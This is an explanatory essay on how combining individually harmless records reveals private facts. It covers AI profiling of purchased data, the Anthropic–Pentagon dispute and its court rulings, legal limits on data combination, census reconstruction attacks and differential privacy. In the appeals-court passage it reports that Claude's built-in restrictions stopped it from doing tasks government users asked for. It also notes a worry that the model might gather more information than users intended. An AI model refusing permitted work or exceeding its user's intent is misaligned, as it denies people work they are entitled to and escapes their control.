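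The government also holds a lot of data it doesn't need to buy. Tax, health and benefit records have traditionally sat in separate agencies, which gave people some practical obscurity even from officials. On 20 March 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against "information silos." It directed agency heads to give designated officials full access to unclassified records, remove internal rules that hindered sharing between agencies, and seek data from state programmes that receive federal money. Trump's stated aims were to reduce duplication and detect fraud.

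Those are reasonable aims for some of the data. An agency that compares its pension payments with a list of deaths can find payments to dead people, and it knows in advance which two lists it needs. The order goes much further. It also treats "unclassified" as a reason to share records, whereas Reagan's 1984 directive warned that unclassified records could reveal secrets when combined. The directive addressed foreign spying and the order addresses waste, but combining the records reveals just as much when an American official does it. Nazzaro (2026), in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, reported that experts saw a new threat to privacy in the administration's data collections when paired with AI.

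### The cost of reading everything

Even a complete collection of records reveals little about most people if nobody has time to read it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in February 2026 that AI was removing this obstacle (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*). He noted that the government could already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and wrote that AI could assemble such "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale."

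In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei said that mass analysis of purchased data wasn't illegal but "was just never useful before the era of AI." That is an exaggeration, since intelligence agencies were buying data for their missions before 2022, and Poindexter had wanted to search commercial records twenty years earlier. But analysts lacked the capacity to study each person's records closely.

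Suppose a human investigator needs a day, at a cost of $400, to compile a profile from purchased records, and an AI agent can do it for $2, about what Lermen and colleagues paid for each attempt to identify a forum user. Profiling 260 million American adults would cost $104 billion by hand, more than any agency could spend on this, but $520 million by machine, which a large agency could afford.

The lower price also changes who is worth investigating. If finding a certain kind of suspect is worth $1 million to an agency, then at $400 a profile, the agency gains by profiling someone only if there is at least a 1 in 2,500 chance that the person is a suspect. At $2, a chance of 1 in 500,000 is enough. The higher price had therefore worked like a crude requirement of suspicion, but no legislature wrote that requirement, so it disappears without a vote. This is the strongest part of Amodei's argument,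 and it requires only that AI be much cheaper than a human analyst, not better.

### The dispute over lawful uses

Amodei made his statement during a contract dispute with the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that barred the military from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead, and the company gave up most of its restrictions but not those two. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations. Anthropic also worried, on technical grounds, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user had intended.

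The Pentagon answered that military decisions belong to the president and the officials he appoints. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. Under Secretary Emil Michael later testified in writing that Anthropic had wanted officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, likewise objected to a vendor of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

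This is a serious objection, because nobody elected Anthropic. A company with different values could use the same power to obstruct a policy that most people support. Anthropic replied that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, and Amodei offered to help it switch.

But the Pentagon's promise to stay within the law doesn't settle Amodei's concern. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans "(which is illegal)." Amodei was worried about buying records and having AI combine them, which he believed was legal. If Parnell didn't count that as surveillance, both men could be right about the law, and a contract for "all lawful uses" would permit what Amodei feared.

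On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, denied Anthropic a fair procedure and failed to meet the requirements of the first law. She wrote that the Pentagon could choose another vendor but could not impose such sweeping penalties. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Once the Pentagon was using a model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what officials asked it.

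On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second law, two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised and necessary, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

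The two rulings differ mainly on the government's motive and how much danger it had to show. Their technical findings can both be true, since Anthropic can't change a model that the Pentagon already has but could train the next one to refuse more. Lin gave weight to the tests that the Pentagon and its cloud providers run on every new model before using it. Those tests should reveal at least the obvious refusals.

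On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

Whichever ruling survives, neither lawsuit was about whether the government may use AI to combine purchased data on Americans. EFF welcomed Lin's decision but didn't think people's exposure to surveillance should depend on private negotiations between the military and an AI company. Anthropic's restriction would have been a weak safeguard because it was only a contract term, the company couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, and Hegseth could choose other vendors.

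### Practice and prediction

American agencies buy personal data in bulk and have used language models for intelligence work. Amodei listed intelligence analysis among the uses of Claude in his statement. It doesn't follow that an agency has used a model on the purchased data to profile most of the population. Amodei described what AI made possible, not something he had caught the Pentagon doing, and his company could not have seen such profiling. In a brief supporting Anthropic, ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, described how much data the Pentagon and other agencies collect, which is a matter of record, and the dangers of applying AI to it, which are still partly a forecast.

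The forecast also assumes that reading the data was most of the remaining work. Someone still has to establish that a phone, a bank card and a web browser belong to the same person, and automating the reading doesn't correct a broker's mistakes. AI can help with the matching too, but an agency can't tell how accurate the matches are without checking a sample of profiles against verified information.

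Defenders of the purchases can reply that the data are lawful to hold, and that it seems odd to forbid a detective to buy location history that an advertiser can buy. A ban on government purchases would also leave the data on sale to everyone else, including foreign intelligence services, a risk ODNI's advisers warned about. But the government, unlike an advertiser, can arrest or deport people. And the lawfulness of each item doesn't show that combining them is harmless, just as the public entries in Charles Medico's record did not oblige the FBI to release the compilation.

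Automated analysis can also produce more errors in total, even when it is more accurate, because it can cover far more people. If human investigators compile 10,000 profiles and make a serious mistake in 1% of them, they wrong 100 people. An AI system ten times as accurate would make such mistakes about 260,000 people if it profiled every American adult. The harm then depends on what officials do with a profile before anyone checks it. Number-plate cameras already pose this problem. Flock's network scans 20 billion vehicles a month, according to The Flaw, so even one misreading in a million would produce 20,000 mistakes a month. The Flaw also describes a case in which the judge reportedly faulted Flock, and a man named Upchurch received a $35,000 settlement from the officer who had arrested him.

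Errors in AI profiles are a reason to limit how officials use them, but a poor reason to object to the analysis itself, because the objection would no longer apply if the systems became accurate enough. The government would then have a correct account of everyone's life, and people who fear surveillance of political opponents should worry more about that than about mistakes.

Investigators would benefit too. The Spokesman-Review acknowledges that bulk data can yield valuable intelligence about foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals, and Amodei himself supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. As with the telephone records, the benefit is likely to be largest in searches that begin with a known person. A small police force looking for a missing child could read in an hour records that would once have taken a team a week. But such a search needs the records of only a few people,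 and investigators can usually ask a judge for access to them.

Foreign governments, too, can now use software to read millions of documents and assemble the pieces, which makes some of Washington's old arguments for secrecy more believable. But they will also find more routes to the same conclusion, so withholding any one document may achieve less than it once did.

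## What limits on combining data have been tried?

Courts, legislatures and statistical offices have tried four main ways to limit how data is combined. Some rules restrict what officials may do with the data. Others apply only to data that can identify someone, and others only to collections above a certain size. Statisticians have worked out mathematical limits on how much published figures can reveal.

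### Limits on purpose

West Germany's 1983 census was to ask residents about their jobs, homes, religious membership, main source of income and journey to work. Local governments could have used the answers to correct their population registers, and statistical offices could have passed records without names to other authorities. After public protests and several legal complaints, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the questions but struck down these transfers in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983*.

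The German judges reasoned that a computer can store a fact indefinitely, retrieve it in seconds and combine it with facts from elsewhere into a nearly complete profile of someone. They concluded that it could "no longer be assumed that any data is insignificant." They used this premise to restrict officials, although American judges in *Marchetti* had used much the same one to leave secrecy decisions to officials. The German judges assessed a piece of data by how the state could use and link it, not only by how intimate it was. They also worried that people who can't tell what the authorities know about them might stay away from a protest.

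The court called the resulting protection a right to informational self-determination. When the state compels people to hand over personal data, a law must specify what the data are for, and officials may not stockpile records that name people for purposes they haven't yet decided on. Under this rule, agencies can't justify bulk collection by arguing that nobody knows which data will matter.

Correcting the registers failed this test because registration offices had to share their data with other authorities, so nobody could foresee where a census answer would end up. Under the law, officials were not allowed to use the answers against the people who gave them, but the judges thought this was not enough. They thought removing names was not enough either, since officials could easily work out whom a record described.

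The Federal Constitutional Court gave statisticians more freedom because nobody can list all the future uses of a census in advance. Statisticians could collect data for many purposes if they kept it confidential and made it anonymous as soon as possible. The judges insisted on these protections partly because people who distrust a census may not answer it truthfully.

The US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 applies mainly when agencies compare computer records to check whether people qualify for federal benefits or to recover debts. The agencies must sign an agreement that states the purpose of the match and the savings they expect, and a board inside each agency must approve it. Before officials stop someone's benefits, they must normally verify the information independently and give the person a chance to contest it. An agreement expires after 18 months unless the board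 renews it for up to another year.

The Act's verification requirement is its most useful part, because a computer can easily confuse two people with similar names. But the Act doesn't cover an agency that buys phone locations to look for unknown suspects, because that agency isn't checking anyone's benefits. The Act also has exceptions for some law enforcement and counterintelligence work. Trump's 2025 order against information silos could remove agencies' internal rules but could not repeal the Act.

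Purpose limits delay useful matches as well as harmful ones, since an official who notices that comparing two lists would expose a fraud may have to wait for a new agreement or law. Their effect also depends on how narrowly legislators define the purpose, because "preventing fraud" could justify comparing almost any two lists of payments. They restrain only people who obey them, so they don't stop a foreign intelligence service that already has the data from combining it.

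### Limits by identifiability

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to information about an identifiable person. To decide whether a person is identifiable, regulators consider "all the means reasonably likely to be used", along with their cost, the time they take and the available technology. A code number can therefore be personal data even without a name attached.

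In the 2016 *Breyer* case, the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the internet addresses a website recorded were personal data, given that the website didn't know who its visitors were but their internet providers did. The court held that the addresses were personal data for the website if it had a legal way to get the providers' information. Mondaq describes this as a relative test, which depends on context.

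The court developed the test in a dispute that followed the 2017 failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors while deciding whether they deserved compensation. According to datenschutz notizen, the board replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to people. It then sent comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees EU institutions, found that the board had failed to tell people what would happen to their data. A lower court partly annulled that decision, reasoning that Deloitte had no realistic or lawful way to identify the people who wrote the comments.

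The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) overturned the lower court's ruling. According to Jones Day (2025), coded data are not always personal data for someone who receives them, but the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data. The board knew who its commenters were at that point, so the fact that Deloitte did not know did not excuse the board from informing them. The case concerned a law for EU institutions, but that law defines personal data the same way as the GDPR (Baker Botts, *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*), so the ruling matters for private companies too.

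Under this approach, the same file can be personal data for one holder and not for another. This suits the mosaic problem better than a fixed label such as "anonymous", which ignores what other data the holder has.

A data holder's means of identifying people can change. A firm that can't identify anyone today may buy a customer list tomorrow, or pass the file to a company that already has one. Cheaper technology, such as the AI agents that can now identify forum users, can have the same effect. A means of identification that was once unlikely to be used can become reasonably likely without any change to the file, and the people described in it won't know that this has happened.

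Laws that protect only identifiable people also leave some secrets unprotected. Strava's world map revealed military bases without identifying any soldiers, so such a law would not have kept the bases off the map.

### Limits by volume

The US Department of Justice (2025) regulates large collections of data even when they contain no names. Its rule, which took effect in April 2025, restricts the transfer of Americans' sensitive data to countries of concern, such as China, and to people and companies tied to them. It bans sales by data brokers but allows some other deals, such as contracts with suppliers, if the American company meets security requirements. For most data, the rule applies once a collection covers more than a certain number of people or devices.

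| Kind of data | Threshold over 12 months |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Certain other biological data, such as large-scale protein measurements | 1,000 people |
| Fingerprints, face scans and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise locations | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a device number | 100,000 people |

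The department could not justify a threshold of exactly 1,000 phones over one of 900 or 2,000. People who commented on the draft wanted higher thresholds, lower ones or none at all, but when the department asked each of them for evidence, it received nothing that would help it choose. It said it could justify differences only in orders of magnitude, such as 100 or 1,000, and that anything finer would be "too speculative".

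This answer concedes most of the objection. A set of 1,001 phones is hardly more dangerous than a set of 999. But speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, and a company can count phones much more easily than it can guess what a Chinese intelligence agency already knows. A rough threshold is defensible if the aim is to give companies a rule they can follow.

A worse problem is that data on even a few devices can be harmful. The Department of Justice cites WIRED journalists who bought phone location data and found up to 189 devices inside Büchel Air Base in Germany, where the United States reportedly stores nuclear weapons. A sale of data on only those devices would fall below the threshold. The department therefore set no minimum for some government-related data, including precise locations inside areas on an official list. This works better than a threshold, but someone has to know which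 places to list, and the list reveals which places the government considers sensitive.

The thresholds also apply separately to each pair of seller and buyer. If ten American companies each sold one Chinese firm the locations of 900 different phones, the firm would have data on 9,000 phones without any seller passing the limit. The rule forbids deliberate evasion, but these sales wouldn't count as evasion if the sellers didn't know about one another. The rule also covers commercial deals, so it can't stop a foreign agent from reading workouts a bodyguard has posted publicly.

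### Where the law welcomes a mosaic

American securities law allows people to profit from a mosaic. Company insiders may not trade on material (that is, important) information that the public lacks. But an analyst may combine public facts with private ones that are individually immaterial, reach a conclusion that would move the share price, and trade on it.

In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, accepted that a company may give an analyst an immaterial fact even if, unknown to the company, that fact completes a revealing mosaic. For example, a manager might tell an analyst that the canteen now opens at night. If the analyst has also read the company's accounts and counted the lorries leaving its factory, these facts together may suggest that sales are rising fast.

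Regulators want financial analysts to combine pieces of information, because this makes share prices more accurate. They object only when one of the pieces is material by itself, so insider trading law judges each piece separately. That would be a mistake if the aim were to prevent the combination. The hedge fund manager Raj Rajaratnam defended himself in 2011 by saying that he had built his trades from a mosaic of research. Prosecutors argued that insiders had told him important secrets, such as companies' unannounced earnings, and the jury convicted him.

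### How accurate totals give away a database

In 1983 the German judges saw no constitutional objection to sharing census data once statisticians had turned it into anonymous statistics. Twenty years later, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that a large enough set of sufficiently accurate statistics can reveal almost all of the original records.

Suppose a database records whether each of 10,000 people has a certain illness. An attacker chooses a random group by tossing a coin for each person, asks how many in the group are ill, and gets an answer that may be wrong by up to five. The attacker then repeats this with many other random groups.

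If a guess at the whole database is wrong about 1,000 people, some of its errors make a group's total too high and others make it too low, but they rarely cancel exactly. Even when the two kinds are equally common, the guess typically misses the true total by about √1,000 / 2, or 16. A guess that misses by more than 10 can't fit the published answer, and each question has roughly an even chance of producing such a miss. After 20,000 questions, the guess has about a 1 in 2^20,000 chance of still fitting every answer.

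There are 2^10,000 possible databases, far fewer than 2^20,000, so almost certainly no guess with 1,000 or more errors fits the answers. The attacker can therefore take any database that does fit and be right about more than 90% of the people. Nobody could check all 2^10,000 possibilities, but Dinur and Nissim showed that a standard optimisation method finds a good one quickly.

This result extends the tracker attack, which subtracts exact totals, to answers that contain small errors. To stay safe against many such questions, the database has to either add errors roughly as large as the square root of the number of people, about 100 in this example, or stop answering.

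### Rebuilding the 2010 census

A census office publishes a huge number of totals, though it doesn't answer questions about random groups. The US Census Bureau released more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census, over 480 for each person counted. Many described single census blocks, some of which had only one resident.

Suppose a block has three residents, two women and a man. One table shows that one resident is over 65, and another shows that neither woman is. A third shows that the only Hispanic resident is over 65. Together the tables reveal that the man is Hispanic and over 65, although no single table does. Anyone with a list of names and addresses can then identify him.

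Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, used 34 sets of published tables to rebuild a record of the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of each person in the country. In results that the Census Bureau released earlier, 46.5% of the rebuilt records exactly matched a real person's census answers. When the bureau used commercial data to attach names, it named the right person in about 38% of its attempted matches, or 17% of the population. With an accurate list of names, addresses, ages and sexes, it correctly named 58% of the population, or 179 million people.

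Critics replied that many of the Census Bureau's matches were luck. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) filled blocks with invented people, drawing their ages and sexes at random and giving everyone the most common race and ethnicity on the block. About 41% of them matched a real resident, not far below the bureau's 46.5%. Ruggles argued that the bureau's match rates were meaningless without such a comparison.

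*A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* goes further and argues that guessing a resident's race from the majority on the block isn't an attack, because a census is supposed to let people make such inferences. If 95% of a neighbourhood is white, a stranger can use that fact about the neighbourhood to guess that a resident is white without learning anything from that resident's census form.

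Muralidhar (2022) objected in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of rebuilt populations could fit the census tables, and that each would attach different names to the records, so an attacker couldn't know which one was right.

These were good objections to the early results, and the 2023 paper partly answers them. Abowd and colleagues showed that in 70% of blocks, an attacker can verify from the published tables alone that every rebuilt record is correct, at least when ages are grouped broadly. But those blocks are mostly small and had 97 million residents in total. Muralidhar's objection is still partly valid for the other blocks, where two-thirds of Americans lived.

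Within the perfectly rebuilt blocks, the researchers looked at 3.4 million people who differed from the most common race and ethnicity on their block and had a unique combination of traits. They inferred these people's race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy, whereas guessing the most common one on the block would have been wrong every time. The danger was therefore real but concentrated in about 1% of the population, and the average match rates had shown it poorly. An attacker also had to know a person's name, address, age and sex already, and would learn only their race and ethnicity.

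### A budget for disclosure

Differential privacy limits how much published results can reveal about any one person, whatever else the reader knows. A statistical office adds random errors, called noise, so that it would be about as likely to publish the same results if that person's record were missing. Let *D* be a database, *D′* the same database without one person, and *M* the procedure that produces the published results. The procedure satisfies differential privacy with a budget of ε if, for every set of possible results *S*,

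P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) is in *S*),

and the same holds with *D* and *D′* exchanged. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

Suppose a survey covers only people with a certain illness, and someone thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a neighbour took part. A release with a privacy budget of 0.1 can multiply those odds by at most e^0.1, or about 1.11, which raises the chance to no more than 10.9%. For a simple count, a common way to achieve this is to add random noise that makes the published figure wrong by 10 people on average.

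The budgets of successive releases add up, a property called composition. Ten releases with a budget of 0.1 each have a combined budget of 1, because each multiplies the odds by at most e^0.1, and together they multiply the odds by at most (e^0.1)^10 = e^1, or about 2.72.

| Releases with a budget of 0.1 each | Combined budget | Odds grow by at most | The neighbour's chance of being in the survey, at most |
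|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 times | 10.9% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.65 times | 15.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.72 times | 23% |
| 100 | 10 | 22,026 times | 99.96% |

Keeping a budget lets an official track the total across releases and stop approving them, instead of judging each release as if it were the first.

Adding the budgets works only if each release uses fresh noise. The two coin tosses that together reveal a secret don't meet this condition, because once the secret is fixed, the first toss determines the second. Releasing both therefore has a budget above zero, even though each alone has a budget of zero.

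Differential privacy doesn't prevent every unwelcome inference. A survey may show that people in one job often have a particular illness, and a reader can then suspect that anyone in that job has it, even someone who never took part. That inference comes from a pattern in the population, which the survey was meant to find.

### The fight over the 2020 census

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, this allowed the bureau to be more open about how its protections affected the data. The errors it introduces mainly harm counts for small places. An average error of 10 people hardly matters in a city of a million, but it makes the count for a block of 20 people nearly useless.

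Early tests of the Census Bureau's noisy data alarmed people who draw voting districts, and officials in Alabama sued. The case was later dropped, and states drew their districts from the noisy data (Michigan Public, *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, 2026). The bureau added no noise to the state totals that decide how many seats each state has in Congress.

The final noise was also smaller than many had feared. For the redistricting data, the bureau set a privacy budget of 19.61, under a slightly looser definition of differential privacy. In the worst case, that would let an attacker's odds of being right about somebody grow more than 300 million times, so the formal guarantee is very weak. Protection in practice was probably much better, because the bureau spread the budget over a huge number of statistics. When Abowd and colleagues tested their attack on the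 2020 method, it failed, but a small budget would have limited every kind of attack, not just the one they tested.

Researchers still disagree about how much the added noise damaged the census data. The statistician Cory McCartan told The Center Square that errors in block data can grow when mapmakers use race to draw districts in fine detail, though he thought other census errors were larger at the level of a whole district. Ruggles told the same outlet that the bureau had added so little noise that the data were "virtually unaffected", and that it had exaggerated the original threat. Both could be right, because an error too small to matter in a district of several hundred thousand people can still make the figures for one street unreliable.

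America First Legal, a conservative law group, sued in 2025 and blamed differential privacy, among other methods, for depriving Florida of seats in Congress. The argument was weak because the state totals contained no noise. According to Loyola Law School, the court dismissed the case on 3 February 2026 because the plaintiffs had sued too late. When they refiled, they dropped the claim about differential privacy.

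The method's opponents then won through an administrative order. On 4 June 2026, the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned adding noise to any new statistics the Census Bureau publishes. The ban also covers swapping records between places, which the bureau had done since 1990. The bureau must instead make figures less detailed ("coarsening"), for example by rounding them or combining small areas. It may withhold figures only as a last resort. A department spokesperson said that indiscriminate noise had undermined confidence in the statistics.

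There is a reasonable principle behind the order. A rounded number is less precise but true, while a noisy number looks exact and is probably wrong. But coarsening doesn't necessarily keep secrets. Dwork et al. (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, describe a county with two towns, each of which has one brewery and one bottling company. To hide the individual firms, the government publishes only totals for pairs of them. With invented numbers, the figures might look like this:

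- The two firms in North Bend employ 40 people.
- The two firms in South Bend employ 25.
- The two breweries employ 50.
- The two bottling companies employ 15.

These totals leave several possibilities open. But suppose only the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company are owned by public shareholders, and a fifth figure puts their combined staff at 35. Adding the 50 brewery workers to those 35 gives 85, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting South Bend's 25 workers leaves 60, twice the North Bend brewery's staff, so that brewery employs 30 people. The published figures together disclose one firm's size, although each is an exact total for two firms.

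The Census Bureau could protect privacy by publishing fewer totals, but that would make the data less useful. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) therefore predicts that the order will lead to less privacy, less usable data or both. Confidentiality law still forbids the bureau to publish figures that identify someone, so data on small places will probably be less detailed. John Abowd, the bureau's former chief scientist, told NPR in a report carried by Michigan Public that most political mapmakers would probably find the resulting data unusable.

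The order doesn't change the published 2020 figures. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the bureau will move its annual American Community Survey fully to the new methods by 2029 and release a trial version of the 2030 census data in mid-2027. Hart reports in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (2026) that the bureau's leaders told a conference in August they were not discontinuing any products. But two days later the bureau indefinitely delayed one set of the survey's 2025 results, and The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, blamed the order. A later administration could revoke the order before 2030.

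### What a budget cannot cover

Differential privacy limits what a new release adds to people's knowledge, however much is already public, but it can't reduce what they already know. A strict privacy budget for the 2030 census could not undo the tables from 2010, because they are on too many computers to recall and people's race and year of birth seldom change. Similarly, if a data broker is selling a woman's medical history, using differential privacy in a health survey won't make her any less exposed.

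A budget also needs someone to keep track of it across all publishers. Suppose ten agencies hold records on the same people, and each publishes ten statistics with a combined budget of 1. Each agency can truthfully say that its statistics multiply the odds by at most 2.72, but for someone who collects all 100 statistics, the limit is 22,026 (the last row of the table). The agencies could share one budget, but they would have to agree on how to divide it, and each would have to publish less or add more noise. No such agreement could include every hospital, app and data broker, let alone people who post about themselves or their neighbours.

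The guarantee also weakens for facts about groups. If 50 soldiers exercise around the same desert base, a map with a privacy budget of 0.1 per person has a budget of up to 5 for the group. Seeing the map could then multiply a viewer's odds that the base is there by up to 148. Adding enough noise to hide all 50 soldiers would hide the base, but it would also hide every village running club.
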